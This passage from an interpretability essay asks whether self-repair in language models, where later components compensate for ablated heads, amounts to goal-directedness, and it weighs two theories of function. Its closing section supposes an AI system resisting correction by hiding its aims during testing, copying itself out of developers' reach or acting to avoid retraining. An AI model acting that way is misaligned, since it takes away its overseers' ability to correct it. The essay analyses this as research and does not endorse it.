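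Self-repair fits even the looser version poorly. It often fails to reach the same end. For example, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model recovered only 32% of the lost contribution. Self-repair also depends on what was damaged. The known backups in GPT-2 Small stood out when researchers removed the name movers, but not when they removed other sets of heads whose loss caused a similar disturbance.

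The stricter version is harder to apply, because the same calculation can look like error correction or not. Take the toy coupling in which a later component adds 0.7(u − x) to an earlier component's output x. The total is

y = x + 0.7(u − x) = 0.3x + 0.7u

The later component seems to compare x with its proper value u and correct most of the difference when the function is written the first way, but the same function written the second way is just a weighted average of two sources of information. We therefore can't tell from the formula alone whether the component is correcting an error.

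The coupling moves the output towards u whether or not u is right. Suppose the right value is 1. If an ablation sets x to 0 while u is still 1, the output is 0.7, which is better than 0. But if x is 1 and u is mistakenly 0, the output is 0.3, which is worse than leaving x alone. A thermostat, by contrast, measures the room temperature it is supposed to control.

On this view, goal-directedness depends on whether a system responds to the results of its own corrections. The response can still follow a fixed rule, as in many thermostats, or be proportional to the error, as in some. The best case for goal-directedness in self-repair is therefore iterative inference, in which each layer reads a running guess that includes the corrections so far. Rushing and Nanda's self-repressing heads, which write less after reading their own output, are some evidence for this. If most self-repair worked this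 way, a forward pass would be about as goal-directed as a thermostat that can adjust the heating a few dozen times.

Even then, the goal would not necessarily be a correct answer. In GPT-2 Small, removing the negative head 10.7 should make the right name more likely, but head 11.10 then suppresses that name more. The network partly preserves its usual output, including the parts that count against the right answer.

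A second view, the selected-effects theory developed by philosophers such as Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, holds that a trait's function is whatever it was selected for doing. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function, because hearts spread through natural selection by pumping blood. By this test, compensation is the function of a self-repair mechanism only if the mechanism was selected for compensating, though having a function is not the same as having a goal.

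Whether regrowth is a selected effect depends on its history. Regrowing the caterpillar is a selected effect in the automaton that trained on damage, because training rewarded regrowth. The other automaton's 30% is a by-product of learning to grow. A planarian's *follistatin* response is probably a selected effect too. It seems to matter only after tissue loss, and many planarians reproduce by tearing themselves in two, so regrowth affects how many descendants they leave.

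For a language model, the closest equivalent to natural selection is gradient descent, which keeps changes to the weights that improve predictions on the training text. The comparison is somewhat loose, because training adjusts one model rather than choosing among competing ones. By this standard, compensating for lost components would be a function only if it improved those predictions. McGrath and colleagues use the biologist Niko Tinbergen's distinction between what a trait does for an animal now and how it came about. They see no benefit from self-repair when the model is in use, but if their natural-dropout conjecture is right, it helps during training.

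Without evidence for that conjecture, most known self-repair looks like a side effect, as the heart's thumping is a side effect of pumping blood. Copy suppression, backup heads and normalisation all compensate for ablations, but they have other reasons to exist. Training probably favoured copy suppression because it stops the model from repeating words wrongly, and backup heads because they copy names in other contexts. Designers included normalisation to make training more stable. GPT-2 is the main possible exception, because its training included dropout, which randomly zeroes activations and so may have favoured self-repair directly.

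The two views can conflict. If training shaped a fixed coupling to cope with dropout, compensation would be its function, even without feedback on its results. A network that refined its answer layer by layer might count as weakly goal-directed on Nagel's view, even if training had never rewarded it for surviving damage. Neither case would show that the model represents an outcome and chooses actions to bring it about, which is what people usually mean when they worry about an AI system's goals.

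### Keeping an output and protecting a goal

One of those worries is that an AI system might resist correction. A system with a goal has a reason to stop its developers from changing that goal, since it would then no longer pursue the original one. It might, for example, hide its aims during testing or copy itself somewhere the developers can't reach. Self-repair could look like a primitive form of this resistance, because the model partly undoes the researchers' interference.

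Self-repair works the same way whatever the output means. Suppose a model answers "yes" when its developers ask whether they may retrain it. Researchers remove a component that the answer depends on, but later components compensate enough that the output is still "yes". Self-repair has then preserved the model's acceptance of retraining, but it would have preserved a refusal in the same way.

Protecting a goal would also require the system to recognize which changes threaten the goal and to act to influence later events. Self-repair affects one prediction at a time and does not stop developers from changing the weights. Editing methods such as ROME succeed despite self-repair. Llama-3.3-70B's restarts under steering extend over many tokens, but visibly off-topic text is enough to trigger them.

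Self-repair can still interfere with correction, whether or not the model has goals. If developers remove a component that contributes to dangerous answers and later components compensate for the loss, the model remains dangerous. Even a model without self-repair could write plans and take actions to avoid retraining.
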